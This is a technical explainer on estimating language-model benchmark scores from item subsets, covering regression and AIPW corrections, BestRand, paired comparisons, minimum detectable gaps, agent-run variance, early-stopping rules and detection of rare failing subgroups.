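A regression pulls its estimates towards the source models' average. Suppose the source models' full scores have a mean of 45% and a standard deviation of six points. On one subset of items, their scores also average 45%, but each model's subset score differs from its full score by a random error with a standard deviation of six points. Half the variance in the subset scores is noise, so the best-fitting line has a slope of 6²/(6² + 6²) = 0.5.

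For a model that gets 55% on the subset, the line predicts a full score of 50%. This is a sensible estimate for a model like the source models, and the typical error falls from 6 points to 4.2. But for a strong model that gets 80% on both the subset and the full set, the line predicts 45 + 0.5 × 35 = 62.5%, which is 17.5 points too low.

Ridge regression also gives a weight of zero to items that every source model fails, because they can't explain any difference between the source models. A stronger model therefore gets no credit for solving them. Most of the regression's error is systematic, since going from 50 items to 200 reduced its gap only from 13.6 points to 11.1, while the gap of the plain average fell from 4.6 to 2.0.

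AIPW's predictions may also be far too low for a strong model. But they are too low by about the same amount on a random subset as on the full dataset, so the correction described in the previous section cancels most of the error, and bad predictions mainly reduce the gain in precision. When the target models were stronger, AIPW's advantage over the plain average fell from 30% to 13%. By the square-root rule, AIPW with 50 items was then about as precise as the plain average of 65 random items.

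The two tinyBenchmarks estimates got worse with stronger targets, but much less than the regressions did. One likely reason is that an IRT model can assign a target a higher ability than any source model has, which raises the target's predicted results on all the untested items. The combined estimate also gives some weight to the target's actual results.

### Twice as many random items

Zhang and colleagues' averages contradict their claim that random sampling with twice as many items beats every other method, even when the targets resemble the sources. For similar targets, the plain average of 100 random items had a gap of 3.3 points, while three methods had smaller gaps with only 50 items, the smallest being 2.7 points. Judging by how the gap shrinks with more items, random sampling would need about 140 items to match the best method with 50.

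The claim does hold for stronger targets, where the plain average had a gap of 3.1 points with 100 items and AIPW had a gap of 4.0 points with 50. An evaluator with a new frontier model would do better to average its scores on 100 random items than to use any of the other ten methods on 50, and the plain average also requires no source models.

AIPW's advantage also shrinks as the subset grows. With 200 items, it was 12% for similar targets and 2% for stronger ones. Some of the benchmarks have only a few hundred items, so a subset of 200 leaves few items to predict.

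### Dependence on similar source models

To measure how closely a target resembles a source model, Zhang and colleagues compared how often the two were right or wrong on the same items with how often this would happen by chance. If $p$ and $p'$ are the two models' accuracies, the expected agreement is $c_{\text{exp}} = pp' + (1-p)(1-p')$. With an observed agreement of $c_{\text{obs}}$, the similarity is

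$$\frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two unrelated models with 80% accuracy would agree on 68% of items. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. The researchers averaged this similarity over all the source models. They also divided each estimation gap by the standard deviation of the target's results, because scores near 0% or 100% are easier to estimate.

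Nearly every method except the plain average had larger errors on less similar targets. This was true even of AIPW, because an unusual model's answers are harder to predict. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 items had a lower average error than random sampling with 100 items, but a higher error on the least similar models. An average over many targets can therefore hide large errors on the unusual ones.

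*DISCO* (2025) presents another method for evaluating models on fewer items. When the source models were the bottom half and the targets the top 30%, the method's advantage over a random subset was about a quarter of what it was in three other splits. The weakest target in that test scored eight points higher than the best source. The paper argues that such a test is unrealistic because the scores of old and new models overlap in practice.

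That is a fair description of most new models, many of which are variants of existing ones. It fits the strongest new models less well, and these are often the ones evaluators are most interested in. In the ChartAct benchmark described earlier, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 scored far higher than any source model.

One response is to choose different source models for each target. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) first tests every target on a small shared set of items, then finds the source models whose predictions agree most with the target's and uses them to choose further items. This should help when the response matrix contains models both similar and dissimilar to the target, but it can't find a similar model if the matrix has none.

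In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) also used the text of the responses. They embedded each model's responses, placed models with similar responses near each other in a low-dimensional space, and predicted the target's score from its position. To test the method on unfamiliar models, they excluded the target's whole model family from the sources. The table gives the average error in points on two tasks, competition mathematics (MATH) and legal reasoning (LegalBench).

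| Questions asked | MATH, plain average | MATH, similar responses | LegalBench, plain average | LegalBench, similar responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.3 | 14.7 | 46.2 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 10.5 | 19.6 | 6.8 |
| 16 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 9.6 | 5.1 |
| 64 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 3.4 |

The method looks best against the plain average with one question, but the plain average can then only be 0% or 100% on a right-or-wrong task. On LegalBench, reporting the source models' average score without running the target model had an error of 9.3 points, so the single question added almost nothing. The LegalBench results for 4 and 16 questions are better evidence that similar responses are informative. On MATH, the plain average was slightly better than the method with 16 questions and much better with 64.

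Helm, Johnson and Priebe also proved that, with enough source models, copying the nearest one's score beats the plain average. They assumed that models with similar responses have similar scores and that some source models will be close to any target. The second assumption is doubtful for a model that is better than all earlier models.

### Errors that all models share

A random subset avoids this dependence on source models, but it can be much easier or harder than the full set. Because every target model runs on the same items, most of their estimated scores are then wrong in the same direction. Ling, Zhong and colleagues analysed this problem in November 2026.

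Let $e_m$ be the subset score of model $m$ minus its full score. The common shift is the average of these errors over all $M$ models:

$$\bar e = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e_m$$

If the models get 74% of the subset's items right on average and 70% of the full set's, the common shift is four points.

To find how large it usually is, suppose that each model's results have standard deviation $\sigma$ across the items and that any two models' results have correlation $\rho$. For $n$ random items from $N$, each error has variance $c^2\sigma^2$, where $c^2 = (N-n)/(n(N-1))$ as in the standard error formula. Any two errors have covariance $\rho c^2\sigma^2$. The variance of their average is therefore

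$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{M c^2\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\rho c^2\sigma^2}{M^2}$$

and its square root is the typical size of the common shift:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n(N-1)}}\;\sigma\,\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}}$$

For a benchmark of 1,000 items, a subset of 100, a standard deviation of 0.45 and a correlation of 0.3, the first factor is 0.095, so each model has a standard error of 4.3 points. With very many models, the last factor is $\sqrt{0.3}$, or 0.55, and the typical common shift is 2.3 points. If the shift is approximately normal, it has a 3% chance of exceeding five points in either direction. The models' average error is at least as large as the common shift, so at least 3% of subsets would have an average error above five points.

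Most draws are much better than that. In the same example, the most likely average error is about 2.9 points, according to the analysis. A random subset therefore usually gives accurate estimates, but occasionally one gives bad estimates for nearly every model. Testing more models on the same subset doesn't help, because the $\rho$ in the formula remains however large $M$ is.

The formula simplifies real data by giving all models the same variance and all pairs of models the same correlation. But the correlations are almost always positive. Across 50 benchmarks, Ling, Zhong and colleagues found positive correlations for an average of 99.4% of model pairs. They attribute this to shared designs and training data, though some correlation would arise anyway because some items are harder than others for all models.

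The common shift probably also explains much of the regressions' success with similar targets. The source models' results on the subset show whether it is too easy, and a regression fitted to those results adjusts for any such bias. AIPW makes a similar adjustment through its predictions.

### BestRand

BestRand, the method by Ling, Zhong and colleagues described earlier, is designed to avoid subsets with a large common shift. The evaluator draws a random pool of items, runs five source models on it, draws 128 random subsets from the pool, and keeps the subset on which the five models' average scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool. The estimate is the target model's plain average on that subset. To choose a subset of 200 items from a benchmark of 10,000, the five source models each answer a pool of 800 items, which takes 4,000 answers in total, compared with 50,000 for full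 runs. All 128 subsets reuse the same answers, so trying more subsets takes almost no extra computation.

The gain depends on how much of the variation in difficulty the source models' results explain. If they explain half of it, a perfect match would reduce the typical common shift in the example from 2.3 points to 1.7, and the chance of a shift above five points from 3% to about 0.25%. The average error would fall by only about 8%, because each model also has errors of its own. BestRand should therefore be more useful for preventing very bad draws than for improving typical ones.

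The results on 70 benchmarks with 20% of the items appeared earlier. The next table gives the average estimation gap, in points, for other subset sizes and adds two older methods.

| Benchmarks | Items kept | Random | BestRand | tinyBenchmarks | Anchor Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2% | 7.37 | 6.27 | 7.45 | 7.68 |
| Text | 10% | 3.17 | 2.67 | 3.26 | 6.78 |
| Text | 50% | 1.05 | 0.85 | 1.45 | 4.72 |
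| Multimodal | 10% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 2.88 | 6.66 |
| Agent | 2% | 13.32 | 11.94 | 13.10 | 12.35 |
| Agent | 10% | 5.48 | 4.82 | 5.96 | 7.84 |
| Agent | 50% | 1.82 | 1.56 | 2.27 | 5.34 |

BestRand had a smaller gap than random sampling in every row. The errors are larger on agent benchmarks partly because these have fewer items. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so a 10% subset has only nine. On OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, BestRand reduced the gap from 5.4 points to 4.4 with about 36 tasks.

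The benefit varied greatly between benchmarks. With 10% of the items, BestRand's average error was 37% lower than that of random sampling on HellaSwag but only 3% lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models may often guess on GPQA, which would make their results less correlated and leave less shared error to remove. BestRand also hardly changed the rankings, as expected, since it mainly removes errors shared by all models.

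An evaluator can match several metrics at once when choosing a subset. For driving tests that measure success, overall driving score, efficiency and smoothness, the researchers kept 35% of the 220 routes. The average error over the four metrics was 2.84 for random subsets, 2.46 when BestRand matched only the success rate, and 2.00 when it matched all four.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues also used 20% of the items to test target models that differed from the source models. When they divided models by score, the sources came from the bottom, top or middle 75%, and the targets were the remaining 25%.

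| Source models | Target models | Random | BestRand | tinyBenchmarks | Anchor Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | High scores | 2.02 | 1.74 | 2.46 | 5.63 |
| High scores | Low scores | 1.78 | 1.61 | 3.03 | 6.96 |
| Middle scores | Low and high scores | 1.81 | 1.60 | 2.34 | 4.94 |
| Some families | Other families | 1.97 | 1.70 | 2.20 | 7.26 |
| Older | Newer | 2.01 | 1.73 | 2.27 | 8.23 |

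BestRand reduced the gap by 10% to 14% in these tests. Like AIPW, it has a safe fallback, because the chosen subset should be about as good as a random one if the source models provide no useful information about the targets. But the test on high-scoring targets was easier than Zhang and colleagues' test, which also left out the models between the bottom half and the top 30%.

The older methods were also at a disadvantage because they had only five source models and the weighted Anchor Points score is meant for ranking. With hundreds of source models, the methods that learn from past results improved, and BestRand was only comparable to the best of them.

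### How much the choice of items matters

Zhang and colleagues concluded that learning to predict the score from the chosen items matters much more than choosing them carefully. Their best evidence is that ridge regression did almost as well on one random subset as on the best of 10,000. In a smaller test on 12 benchmarks, Ling, Zhong and colleagues compared 14 existing methods with random sampling, again with five source models. Only ZipBench had a lower average error than random sampling, at 2.68 points compared with 2.89. MINCE, which relies on a random draw, had an error of 3.06, so differences of about 0.2 points may be due to chance.

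BestRand, however, takes a plain average as random sampling does, so its lower errors must come from the choice of items. In the comparison by Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao described earlier, items chosen by mRMR also gave a smaller gap than the best of 10,000 random subsets when both used the same kind of regression.

These results are compatible if choosing items and correcting the score remove some of the same error. A regression can adjust for a subset that is too easy, so selection helps less when the score is corrected than when it isn't. The gains from selection in 2026 are modest, roughly 10% to 20% in most of these tests, and the gain from mRMR disappears when the targets are much stronger than the sources.

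The tests of BestRand left out the most useful comparison, which is with ridge regression on random items and with AIPW. AIPW could have used the same five source models. Combining BestRand with AIPW is not straightforward, because AIPW's correction assumes that the evaluator knows each item's chance of selection, and BestRand's search changes those chances.

For a model that may be stronger than all the source models, an evaluator should avoid regressions that predict the full score directly. A random subset with the AIPW correction is a better choice if source results are available. BestRand is reasonable if the evaluator can run a few source models and plans to test many target models. If neither applies, a larger random subset is the simplest option. Ling, Zhong and colleagues recommend running the full benchmark for final results where possible.

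## Ranking models that score close together

An error that is the same for every model doesn't change their order, which is why BestRand made scores on agent benchmarks more accurate but hardly affected the rankings. If the errors for two models differ by two points, this can reverse their order when the models are one point apart, but not when they are ten points apart.

### Paired differences

Suppose models A and B answer the same items. For each item, let $D$ be A's result minus B's, so $D$ is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if they do equally well. The average of $D$ is the gap between the two scores, and its variance on a single item is

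$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance between two models' scores is usually positive because the same items tend to be hard for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends a paired comparison, which analyses the differences item by item. Comparing two published scores using only their separate standard errors leaves out the covariance and overstates the uncertainty in the difference.

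For right-or-wrong results there is a simpler formula. Let $d$ be the share of items on which only one model is right, and $\delta$ the gap between the models. Since $D^2$ is 1 on those items and 0 on the rest, $\mathrm{Var}(D) = d - \delta^2$. With $n$ random items from a full set of $N$, the variance of the measured gap is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\delta) = \frac{d-\delta^2}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}$$

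Suppose two models disagree on 10% of the items in a very large full set. Only A is right on 6%, only B is right on 4%, and both are right on 74%, so A scores 80% and B scores 78%. The variance of $D$ is 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996, so on a subset of 100 items the gap has a standard error of 3.2 points. If the evaluator tested each model on its own random 100 items, the standard error would be 5.8 points, and each model would need more than three times as many items to match the precision of the paired comparison.

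Even with pairing, 100 items are too few to reliably rank two models that are two points apart. The models disagree on only about ten of the items. A comes out ahead 68% of the time and B 21%, and they tie the rest of the time. The next table gives the number of items needed for different gaps, again with 10% disagreement. The middle column settles ties by a coin toss. The last column gives the number needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level.

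| True gap (points) | Items to get the order right 80% of the time | Items for a significant result 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 480 |
| 2 | 180 | 1,950 |
| 1 | 700 | 7,800 |

Halving the gap takes about four times as many items. The last column is about 11 times the middle one because the true gap has to be 2.8 standard errors instead of 0.84. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula behind it:

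$$N^* = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of $D$. Kotawala also compared five open models of seven to eight billion parameters on four benchmarks, which gave 40 comparisons. Without pairing, the median comparison would have needed 2.15 times as many items.

Most pairs of models are harder to separate than the pair in the example. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to the variance of one model's results. That variance is 0.16 for a model that scores 80%, so a typical pair would need about 60% more items than the table gives.

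### The smallest gap a subset can rank

The formula covers random subsets, but not subsets that a method has chosen. Yauney and colleagues measured how well both kinds rank pairs of models. They grouped the pairs by their gap on the full set, in steps of half a point, and counted how often the subset put each pair in the same order. The minimum detectable accuracy difference, or MDAD, is the smallest gap at which the subset gets the order right at least 80% of the time:

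$$\text{MDAD} = \min\{g : \Pr(\text{A leads on the subset} \mid \text{A leads by } g \text{ on the full set}) \ge 0.8\}$$

They started with up to 470 models from public leaderboards and kept those with complete results. In each of 50 trials, they used 300 models as source models and 50 others as targets, and chose subsets of 10 to 1,000 items (at most 200 for GPQA). The full set in each trial was a random half of the benchmark. They compared uniform random sampling, random sampling with equal numbers of items from each subtask, stratification by confidence, Anchor Points, tinyBenchmarks, and a method that spreads items out according to the source models' answers.

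| Benchmark | Items | Models | Range of accuracy | Lowest MDAD of any method, 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10,631 | 366 | 27–76% | 3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 447 | 10–59% | 3.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 5,761 | 409 | 25–75% | 6 |
| GPQA | 448 | 420 | 21–45% | 6.5 |

For BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the paper's abstract gives four points, but the results section gives six. Most methods did far worse than the figures in the table. With 10 items from MMLU, the MDAD was 12.5 points for tinyBenchmarks and 20 for random sampling.

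Every method had an MDAD of two points or less by about 250 items, which is also where random sampling caught up with the other methods on the three larger benchmarks. On GPQA it caught up at 200 items, but this means little because the subsets came from a half of GPQA with only 224 questions, so any two subsets of 200 are nearly the same. Adding source models helped much less than testing slightly more items. The subsets ranked models about equally well on the half of the benchmark they didn't come from, except that most MDADs rose by about one point when the methods chose items separately for each subtask.

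The models in these tests differ a lot, but developers often have to choose between similar ones. Yauney and colleagues therefore looked at 32 instruction-tuned models with eight billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method had an MDAD of at least five points, and 51% of the pairs of models were no more than five points apart. With 1,000 items, most methods had an MDAD of two points, but 21% of the pairs were still no more than two points apart.

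A subset can fall short of the 80% threshold and still do better than chance, so Yauney and colleagues go a little too far in saying that it is unlikely to preserve the order of such pairs. If the MDAD is five points, the normal approximation suggests the subset correctly orders models 2.5 points apart about 66% of the time, and models one point apart about 57% of the time. That may be good enough to decide which of two models to try first, but it's poor evidence that one is better. Even when two models differ by the full MDAD, the subset can put them in the wrong order one time in five.

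### Why Anchor Points stops improving

Of the methods compared, Anchor Points had the lowest MDAD with 10 items and the highest with 1,000. On MMLU-Pro, increasing the subset from 50 items to 100 reduced random sampling's MDAD from 6.6 points to 4.4, but Anchor Points' MDAD only from 4.1 to 3.7.

Yauney and colleagues suggest that Anchor Points leads on small subsets because it chooses items by how their results correlate across models, which is close to what MDAD measures. Ties are probably another reason. With ten right-or-wrong answers, a model's score can only change in steps of ten points. Two models ten points apart that disagree on a quarter of the items will tie on about 22% of random subsets of ten, and MDAD counts a tie as a failure. Anchor Points averages the models' confidence in the correct answers, so exact ties are very unlikely.

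Its trouble with larger subsets comes from uneven clusters, because each chosen item is weighted by the size of its cluster. With 10 items from MMLU-Pro, the clusters are fairly even. With 1,000 items, however, 47% of the clusters contain a single item and the largest 10% contain half of the benchmark, so the target model's results on 100 items determine half of its score.

If the errors on different items are independent, a weighted average is about as precise as a plain average of $1/\sum w_c^2$ items, where $w_c$ is the weight of cluster $c$. When 100 items share half of the weight and 900 share the other half, running all 1,000 gives the precision of a plain average of at most 360. The clusters in tinyBenchmarks are much more even. With 1,000 items, only 5% of the clusters have a single member and the largest 10% contain 21% of the benchmark, so the same calculation gives a limit of about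 880.

### What a rank correlation hides

A subset's ranking can correlate highly with the full-data ranking and still put close models in the wrong order, because most pairs of models in a large collection are far apart and easy to order. Suppose 20 models form ten pairs, with one point between the two models in each pair and ten points between neighbouring pairs. If a subset reverses every close pair and gets everything else right, a developer using it to choose between the two models in a pair would always pick the worse one. But only 10 of the 190 comparisons are wrong, so Kendall's τ is still 0.89.

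The correlation also depends on how widely the models' scores are spread. With 10 items chosen by Anchor Points, τ was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA, even though the subsets could distinguish gaps of about the same size (the MDAD was about six points on both). The models' scores spanned 50 points on BIG-Bench Hard but only 24 on GPQA, so GPQA had more pairs of models with close scores.

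This also helps explain why small subsets often identify the best models correctly. In the group of 32 similar models, the top model was more than five points ahead of two-thirds of the others, while a model in the middle was more than five points away from only a third.

To judge whether a particular comparison is reliable, an evaluator should therefore look at MDAD or at the standard error of the difference between the two models' scores. Average score error can also mislead. With 100 items from MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points had larger score errors than random sampling but a lower MDAD, because many of its errors shifted both models' scores in the same direction.

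### When the full set is too small

Running every item shows which model scored higher on those items, but it may not show which would score higher on new items of the same kind. In 11 of Kotawala's 40 comparisons, the gap was too small for the full benchmark to detect with 80% probability. These 11 included all seven gaps of two points or less and none above five points. Among the top ten models on a public MMLU-Pro leaderboard, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models were too small, even with 12,032 questions.

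Taking the questions' 14 subjects into account raised this to six of nine. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart. Detecting that difference would normally take only 432 questions, but it was concentrated in certain subjects, so the estimate rose to 13,621. This adjustment makes sense for generalising to other subjects, but it's too pessimistic for someone who only cares about these 14.

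A benchmark of this size would often miss a true gap smaller than this limit, and a subset is even less likely to detect it. An observed gap below the limit can still be statistically significant, and it doesn't show that the models are equally good.

### Agents that give different results each time

Models that score close together are harder to rank on agent benchmarks, because these benchmarks have few tasks and the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models with two sets of agent software at two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its words. They repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, making 60,000 attempts. The same agent's highest score was 2.2 to 6.0 points above its lowest.

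Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose the most likely token (a word or part of a word), didn't remove the variation. In one case, two attempts began with 93 identical tokens and then differed slightly in wording. One attempt searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, for an agent with typical variation, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine full runs of each version, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. This only establishes which version is better on these 500 tasks. Generalising to new tasks would also require accounting for the choice of tasks.

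The variation often comes from particular tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), five identical runs of a coding agent covered 32 combinations of a task and a simulated user. The agent passed 15 in every run, failed one in every run, and had mixed results on the other 16.

Averaging over several attempts reduces this kind of error, but pairing doesn't cancel it, since one agent's luck on a task is independent of the other's. In Wang's example, two models each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Their scores have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant with separate standard errors, 8 points with a paired comparison, and 2 to 4 points if the evaluator also averages over many answers to each problem.

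This might suggest testing a few tasks many times, but new tasks are usually a better use of the same number of attempts. Let $\sigma_t^2$ be the variance across tasks of the true difference between two agents, and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance that comes from luck in one attempt by each agent. With $K$ attempts at each of $n$ tasks, the variance of the measured gap is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\delta) = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{nK}$$

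The second term depends only on the total number of attempts, $nK$, while the first falls as the evaluator adds tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 89 tasks, $\sigma_t^2$ is 0.10 and $\sigma_r^2$ is 0.15. Ten attempts at each of 45 random tasks give a standard error of 3.8 points. Five attempts at each of the 89 tasks add up to almost the same total but give a standard error of 1.8 points. Repeating tasks makes sense once the evaluator has run them all, or if setting up a new task is much more expensive than repeating an old one.

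The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts at each task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026), which proposes comparing two versions of a coding agent on a fixed selection of tasks. Comparing methods for improving agents requires even more repetition, because a method can produce a better or worse agent each time. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, detecting a gap of 6.6 points between two methods would take 6 repetitions of each, a gap of 3.4 points would take 23, and a gap of 1.2 points would take 181. These gaps are the upper quartile, median and lower quartile of the improvements reported in nine papers.

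### Deciding from part of an agent benchmark

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, tested a rule for deciding from part of a benchmark whether a new agent is better. The evaluator first decides how large an improvement has to be to matter. After running some of the tasks, the evaluator resamples the paired differences many times and accepts the new agent if it leads by more than the required amount and no more than 5% of the resamples disagree. The evaluator uses a similar test to reject the agent, and otherwise leaves the comparison unresolved.

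Suppose that out of 100 tasks, the new agent alone solves 14 and the old one alone solves 4. The new agent leads by ten points, with a standard error of 4.1. If any improvement is enough, the rule accepts the new agent, because it is level or behind in fewer than 1% of resamples. If the improvement has to exceed five points, the rule gives no decision, because the lead is five points or less in about 14% of resamples.

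Huang applied the rule to public results as if the evaluation had stopped early, and compared its decisions with those from the full benchmark. A partial run counted as sufficient if at most 5% of decisions were wrong in either direction and at most 25% of comparisons were unresolved. The rule also required each group of tasks, such as those from one code repository, to appear roughly in proportion to its size. *ParEvalLayer* (Huang and Shen, 2026) later added OSWorld-Verified. The table gives the smallest share of tasks that was sufficient for each of three required improvements.

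| Benchmark | Tasks | Any improvement | More than 5 points | More than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps) | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 359 | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 496 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | over 95% | 55% | 35% |

On the first three benchmarks, about 70 to 90 tasks were enough to tell which agent was better in most comparisons. The tau-bench result is the least certain, since it involves only four agents.

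The 90% figure for SWE-bench Verified is probably due more to the rule than to similarity between the agents. On both SWE-bench Verified and AppWorld, about 70% of agent pairs are more than ten points apart, and the required share of SWE-bench Verified tasks is the same for all three thresholds. With a quarter of the tasks, 94% of comparisons were unresolved under the rule. If a repository has only one task, a random quarter of the benchmark misses it three times in four, and the comparison then stays unresolved however large the gap. Huang also links the late decisions to repository coverage. Requiring every group to be represented is a sensible precaution, but an evaluator can meet the requirement early by deliberately including the smallest groups and weighting the results.

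The rule is also too cautious near the end of a run. Suppose two agents disagree on 20% of tasks and one leads by ten tasks after 285 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite. About 10% of resamples put the leader level or behind, so the rule gives no decision. But the other agent would have to gain ten tasks on the last 15 to draw level, and the two would normally disagree on only about three of those. The resampling leaves out the finite-set correction, so it treats the 285 tasks as a sample from an endless supply. This is right for predicting performance on new tasks, but Huang wanted to reproduce the full benchmark's result. In checks with different numbers of resamples, at most 1.4% of decisions were wrong, far below the 5% allowed, which also suggests the rule could decide sooner.

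Requiring a larger lead can make close comparisons easier. If A leads B by three points, the result is three points above the threshold when any lead counts, but seven points below it when the lead has to exceed ten points. The larger gap makes it easier to conclude that A's lead is too small. This helps explain why the share for SWE-bench Lite falls from over 95% to 35%.

Running the cheapest tasks first is a poor way to save money. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of tasks accounted for 11.5% of the cost but never covered the three types of customer service in the right proportions. Evaluators who always made a decision from these tasks would have rejected the better agent in four of the five comparisons where it led by more than five points.

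Huang and Shen found that 36% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were still unresolved after 95% of the running time. Few of the decisions were wrong, but reporting only their accuracy would hide how often the rule made no decision. They therefore recommend reporting the share of unresolved comparisons along with the required improvement and the decision rule. Their tests check each partial run once and average any repeated attempts. An evaluator who keeps checking during a live run would therefore need a stopping rule designed for repeated checks, and enough attempts to measure how much each agent's results vary.

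Ling and colleagues likewise advise leaving a comparison unresolved when the subset can't show which of two agents is better. The evaluator can then run more tasks or, if none are left, repeat the ones where the agents' results vary. If the likely difference is too small to matter, it makes more sense to stop testing and choose the cheaper agent.

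## Why small failing subgroups go unseen

Two models with almost the same score can fail on different items, and a serious group of failures may be too small to affect the score much. Suppose a model gets 95% of ordinary items right but only 10% of a subgroup that makes up 2% of a very large full set, as in the earlier example of a subset that misses 2% of the data. The model scores 93.3% overall, although the subgroup accounts for more than a quarter of its errors.

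An evaluator can overlook a small subgroup on which the model fails because the subset contains none of its items, or too few to measure the model's accuracy on them. The subgroup may also carry so little weight in the average, or in the distance that a selection method minimises, that leaving it out barely changes either one. Or the features, labels or source models may not distinguish its items from the rest.

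### Missing the subgroup by chance

If a subgroup makes up a share $w$ of the full set, the chance that $n$ random items include none of its members is

$$(1-w)^n$$

A random sample of 100 items has a $0.98^{100}$, or 13%, chance of containing no members of a 2% subgroup. For a 95% chance of including at least one member, the evaluator needs $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.98 = 148.3$ items, which rounds up to 149. Both calculations assume independent draws. Drawing 100 items without replacement from a full set of 1,000 slightly lowers the chance of missing the subgroup, to 12%.

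A real evaluation set probably has several rare subgroups. If there are ten, each with 2% of the items, a random subset of 100 items misses at least one subgroup entirely 77% of the time. The subset needs about 260 items to have a 95% chance of including all ten.

A subset can include a member of a failing subgroup and still miss the failure, because the model may get that item right. If a subgroup makes up 2% of the data and the model fails on 90% of it, a random subset of 100 items has an 84% chance of containing at least one of those failures. If the model fails on 30% of the subgroup, the chance is 45%.

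### Too few items to measure

One or two failures aren't enough to show that a model is bad at a whole subgroup. The last column of the next table gives the highest accuracy on the subgroup that a 95% Wilson interval allows if the model fails every subgroup member in the subset.

| Random items | Chance of no members | Expected members | Highest plausible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 2 | 66% |
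| 149 | 5% | 3 | 56% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 10 | 28% |
| 1,500 | almost zero | 30 | 11% |

If a subgroup makes up 2% of the data, a random sample needs 1,500 items to contain 30 of its members on average, and nearly 2,000 to have a 95% chance of containing at least 30. Thirty members are enough to detect a very large failure. If the model gets three of them right, the confidence interval for its accuracy on the subgroup runs from 3% to 26%. Thirty are too few to detect a moderate failure, since 24 right answers give an interval from 63% to 90%.

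Small samples also cause false alarms. Suppose a model gets 90% of every subgroup right, and two members of each subgroup are tested. The model has a 1% chance of failing both members of a given subgroup. Across 50 subgroups, there is a 39% chance that this happens at least once.

An evaluator who already knows which items belong to the subgroup can draw 30 of them directly, instead of drawing 1,500 items overall, and weight the results as in stratified sampling.

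### When the subset shows no failures

Suppose a model gets all 300 items in a random subset right. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The evaluator therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$, so the general limit is

$$p \le \frac{3}{n}$$

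This is the rule of three, which is common in medicine. A failure rate of 1% could come from scattered mistakes, or from the model failing on half of a subgroup that makes up 2% of the data.

The rule also applies within a subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and gender groups in drug trials. A random subset of 300 items contains about six from a 2% subgroup. The approximation is poor for so few items, but solving $(1-p)^6 = 0.05$ gives an upper limit of 39% on the subgroup's failure rate. So even if the model answers all 300 items correctly, it might fail on more than a third of the subgroup.

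These limits assume that the evaluator notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm in a trial before interpreting a count of zero. If an automatic grader catches only half of a model's wrong answers, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 apparent successes is 2% instead of 1%.

### Borrowing strength from other subgroups

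When a subgroup has few results, an evaluator can combine them with results from other subgroups. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. They use it, for example, to estimate unemployment in districts where a survey reached only a few people. The simplest version is a weighted average of the subgroup's observed accuracy $\hat p_h$ and the mean accuracy $\bar p$ of all subgroups:

$$\tilde p_h = \omega_h\,\hat p_h + (1-\omega_h)\,\bar p, \qquad \omega_h = \frac{A}{A + s^2/n_h}$$

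Here $A$ is the variance of the true accuracies across subgroups, $s^2$ is the variance of a single outcome, and $n_h$ is the number of tested items in the subgroup. With fewer tested items, the estimate is closer to the mean.

Suppose the subgroups' accuracies have a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of five points, so $A$ is 0.0025 and $s^2$ is about 0.09. With 30 items per subgroup, borrowing strength reduces the typical error from 5.5 points to 3.7. With two items, it reduces the error from 21 points to 4.9.

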